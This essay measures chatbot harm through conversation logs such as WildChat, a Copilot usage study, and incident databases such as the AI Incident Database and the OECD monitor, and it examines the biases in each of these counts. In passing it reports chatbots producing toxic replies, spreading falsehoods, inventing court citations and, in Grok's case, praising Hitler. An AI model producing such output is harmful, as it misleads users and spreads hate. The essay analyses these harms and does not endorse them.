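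The formula also weights all harmful outputs equally, so a racist joke that one person requested counts as much as a program used to commit a serious theft.

### What conversation logs contain

Measuring the harm rate directly requires a record of ordinary conversations, including those that nobody complained about. Chatbot companies have such records but publish little from them. The best public substitute is *WildChat* (2024), for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues put two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account in return for permission to publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses.

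Two programs that detect toxic text then checked every user message and chatbot reply. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of messages and 6.58% of replies, while both flagged only 3.73% of messages and 2.50% of replies. The team read some of the text on which the programs disagreed and found that most of it was toxic, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth.

Most of this toxic text was sexual. OpenAI's moderation filter, one of the two programs, flagged 6.05% of user turns, and 88.51% of those were sexual. That leaves about 0.7% of user turns flagged only for other reasons, such as hate, violence or self-harm, though some of the sexual turns may also have been hateful. An adult who asks for an explicit story and gets one has not obviously been harmed, so 6.58% would be a very misleading rate of harm from hate speech. Neither program looked for false statements or malicious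 code.

The trend in toxicity is more informative than its level. In April and May 2023, replies were toxic more often than requests. After June, the share of toxic replies dropped sharply below that of toxic requests and kept falling. Zhao and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to an update OpenAI made to its models on 27 June.

If the novelty of provoking a chatbot had worn off, the effect would have appeared in the requests. Suppose that a share $u$ of user turns is toxic, that a toxic turn gets a toxic reply with probability $a$, and that a harmless turn gets one with probability $b$. The share of toxic replies is then

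$$t = ua + (1-u)b, \quad \text{so} \quad t - u = b - u(1 - a + b).$$

Toxic replies fell behind toxic requests. Fading novelty would have kept them ahead, because it would lower $u$ and leave $a$ and $b$ unchanged, which would increase the right-hand side. Either the chatbot became less likely to give a toxic reply, or toxic requests became more common, whereas fading novelty would make them less common. The timing also favours safeguards as the explanation, because people get bored gradually and at different times, while an update changes the answers for everyone at once.

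The argument isn't conclusive. Users could have moved on to milder material that the programs rarely flagged, which would lower $a$ and $b$ without any change to the model. The team also suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October to save money. If GPT-4 had been giving more of the toxic replies, its absence would explain some of the drop, but it would not easily explain why the share of toxic replies kept falling after GPT-4 came back.

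WildChat also began more than four months after ChatGPT's launch, so it has nothing from the weeks when the novelty was greatest. And its users were unusual. They had agreed to let researchers publish their conversations, but they had no account that could connect them to what they wrote, which probably attracted people with something embarrassing to ask. The same OpenAI filter gives very different results for other collections:

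| Collection | Toxic user turns | Toxic chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, conversations that users chose to share | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a free public site for trying many models | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |

Toxic requests were almost 40 times as common in WildChat as in ShareGPT. The same model could have very different harm rates in a chatbot for schools and in one for anonymous strangers. The figures for LMSYS-Chat-1M come from a sample of only 1,000 examples.

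The public data can't show whether the decline continued after May 2024. The largest public release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but it contains only conversations that no filter had flagged as toxic. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) noted this limit in *Worth the Wait?*, which used the release to study how long people will wait for an answer. Anyone who measured toxicity in that release would find almost none in any month. A newer collection, *sharetrawl*, keeps toxic output and had 244,484 conversations from nine platforms by September 2026. But users chose to share all of them publicly, so it has the same weakness as ShareGPT.

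### Do people change how they use chatbots?

The novelty argument assumes that people begin by playing with a chatbot and later rely on it for routine work. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested something close to this on about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine. They followed each person for up to six months in 2024 and excluded anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months, so that most would be new users. A language model sorted each conversation by purpose and subject.

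Individual users barely changed. The clearest shift was from exploring to repeating, with people pursuing 10% to 30% fewer different purposes and subjects in the last quarter of their active days than in the first. Heavy users also made slightly less small talk, which was rare to begin with. This modestly supports the idea that novelty wears off, but in WildChat the less active users explored more over time.

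Use of Copilot changed about three times as much across all users as it did for individuals. Between April and September, simple requests to look up a fact fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while more complex research rose from 12.7% to 19.2%. Hicke and Tomlinson traced such changes mainly to new users, who used Copilot differently from those who joined earlier.

A chatbot that answers fewer factual questions has fewer chances to get a fact wrong, so the share of conversations containing a falsehood could fall even if the model had not improved and users had learned nothing. The share could also rise if users took on long research tasks, which involve many more factual statements than quick lookups. A change in the harm rate $h$ may therefore have more to do with who is using the chatbot than with how well it works.

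The study also offers slight evidence that people learn which questions chatbots handle badly and stop asking them. More active users asked less often for help in reaching a particular website, the task that chatbots in WildChat completed least often. But the share of tasks that Copilot completed rose by at most 2% over a user's time with it. Even this figure is uncertain, because two people who judged the same conversations agreed only 62% of the time on whether Copilot had completed the task.

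Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure harm. Many of their new Copilot users had probably tried ChatGPT in the previous year and a half, so the novelty may have worn off before the study began. They also found that WildChat's users resembled the heaviest Copilot users and that its data included many automated requests, which is another reason not to apply WildChat's toxicity rates to ordinary people.

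### What incident databases count

Journalists and politicians often measure AI's harms by counting incidents. The most cited source is the AI Incident Database, an online collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Its annual total stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database covers all kinds of AI, including driverless cars and facial recognition.

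Human editors decide whether a submission qualifies, and nearly all submissions are press reports. Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, told TIME magazine that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). He also warned that all the world's reporting covers only a fraction of the harm people experience.

The editors' searches also affect the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described the 109 entries added between February and April 2026. Many concerned older events that he had found by searching news and fact-checking sites in southeastern Europe, including fake medical advertisements that circulated in Croatia and Bulgaria in 2024. Such searches make the record fairer, but they also raise the total for 2024 two years later, and a similar search in another region would raise it again.

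*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets out the obstacles between a harm and a database entry. As the 2026 paper describes it, an incident has to pass through six filters:

1. The harm has to be detectable.
2. Someone has to recognise it as a failure of AI.
3. Someone has to make a record of it, and the record has to survive.
4. The record has to reach a person who reports it.
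5. The database has to pick up the report.
6. The report has to fit the database's definition.

The chance of a case getting through all six filters is the product of its chances at each one, so small changes compound. If each filter let through half the cases that reached it, about 1.6% of all cases would end up in the database. If each let through 60%, 4.7% would, and the count would triple even though the amount of harm had stayed the same.

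The filters affect the three harms very differently. Grok's praise of Hitler passed all six within a day because it was public, shocking and obviously the work of a chatbot. A false answer that the user believes fails at the first filter. A company that loses data to hackers knows it was harmed but may never learn that the hackers used a chatbot, so the case fails at the second filter.

Court filings show how large the gap can be. Charlotin's collection of court decisions about AI-invented material grew by about five a day in 2026, or some 450 in three months. Only ten of Atherton's 109 entries from three months covered unreliable documents of any kind, including legal filings, policy papers and news articles. There was no reason to list hundreds of similar cases separately, but anyone who used Atherton's entries to estimate how often lawyers cite fake cases would get a figure too low by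 a factor of at least 40.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the press prefers surprising or controversial cases, and that such data usually reflect how people report more than how often things happen. The first lawyer to cite an invented case made international news, but the two-thousandth gets little coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, finds that growing public interest in AI inflates incident counts, while growing familiarity biases them the other way because people report fewer incidents. If the second bias becomes stronger, complaints could level off while harm continues to grow.

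*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that these databases define an incident as a single event, which excludes damage that builds up slowly. For example, the prejudice against African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found in language models might affect thousands of decisions without producing one event that a journalist could describe.

A single entry can also describe almost any amount of harm. The database lists Check Point Research's account of malicious code on criminal forums as one incident with 25 reports, though the account covered only three cases and no known victims. The number of reports isn't a reliable measure of public interest either, because one volunteer often submits many of the reports on an incident.

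The breakdown by type of harm is no easier to interpret. Researchers at MIT FutureTech used a language model to sort the database's entries. As Booth noted, reports of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, but NewsGuard announced that same year that chatbot falsehoods had doubled. Reports of malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, had risen eightfold since 2022. Some kinds of false content could belong in either category, depending on whether the press report revealed an intention to deceive. Much of the malicious use also involved fake video rather than chatbots.

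The counts also don't show which companies are most dangerous. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links more of its 1,901 incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US stock market regulator except Google's parent, Alphabet. But OpenAI has the best-known chatbot, so people use it more and journalists are more likely to name it. According to the paper, incident databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

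### When tests and warnings count as incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection that needs no human editors. Its software takes in about 1,000 news events related to AI each day, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm, including "harm to property, communities or the environment", and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Monthly incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

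This collection lists NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the source of the doubling claim, as an incident titled *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year*. The models' stated reasoning was that the chatbots were spreading falsehoods and so harming communities. But NewsGuard's analysts typed all the prompts themselves, posing as propagandists for a third of the prompts. The false answers went to people who already knew they were false, and the entry names no one who was misled.

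Real users very likely ask similar questions and get similar answers, so the audit is good evidence that harm was taking place, which is a reason to list it. But no one suffered harm in the audit itself, and a total of the listings counts it the same as a theft or an injury.

All 19 news articles attached to the entry were about the same audit, but the models labelled 18 as describing an incident and one as describing only a hazard. The software uses the majority label for the entry, so the label can depend on how journalists worded their stories.

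Criticism alone can create an entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Of the 17 latest entries on 5 December 2026, 11 were hazards. One was a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service about the dangers of AI, another was a warning from Bill Gates to the US Congress, and a third was an investor's prediction that AI could wipe out humanity. These warnings may be right, but they are not themselves harms. Two more entries described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, caused by fears that AI would break its encryption. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor's software is likely to treat articles that appear more than four days after an event as a separate event, which would give long-running stories extra entries.

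The OECD describes the collection as an automated monitor of "media discourse", and it is useful as one. The OECD also compares incidents with the total volume of AI news, which is a reasonable way to allow for growing press interest. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026) reported in January that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI-related events was stable, and by December the monitor's front page reported that the share had fallen. But AI news includes share prices, product launches and elections, so a boom in business coverage would lower the share of incidents even if chatbots were harming more people.

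### Comparing the counts with something firmer

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check a database built from press reports, because California requires companies to report collisions. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, divided the history of a type of incident into six phases, much as epidemiologists divide an outbreak. They then tried to identify the phases from the AI Incident Database alone and compared the result with the phases in California's records. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

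$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the two sources agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and pure chance gives 0. The result was 0.062. Experts who read the same data did better than the statistics and recovered some of the turning points, so the entries do contain useful information, but the count by itself was nearly worthless as a guide.

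The database could miss an even larger share of chatbot harms than of car crashes, because a false answer is much easier to overlook than a crash.

Rough comparisons suggest that incidents have not grown faster than usage. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, while the share of people using AI every week rose by almost 90% in the six countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed. On these figures, incidents per user fell by nearly a fifth. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combined several sources, including company disclosures and lawsuits. It apparently also found that incidents fell relative to usage, since it argues that inflated incident counts would make the decline look smaller than it was.

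These comparisons are weak evidence that chatbots became safer. As in the invented example, incidents per user would also fall if people stopped reporting things that no longer surprised them. The surveys count people, not conversations, so someone who uses a chatbot ten times a day counts the same as someone who uses it once a week. If each user had more conversations in 2025, incidents per conversation fell by more than a fifth.

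A compulsory record of chatbot failures would help, but existing laws don't create one that covers most of these harms. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on the most powerful models both require developers to report incidents to the authorities, though Booth noted that only the most serious or safety-critical ones qualify. A major cyberattack might, but an invented court case or a racist answer almost certainly would not.
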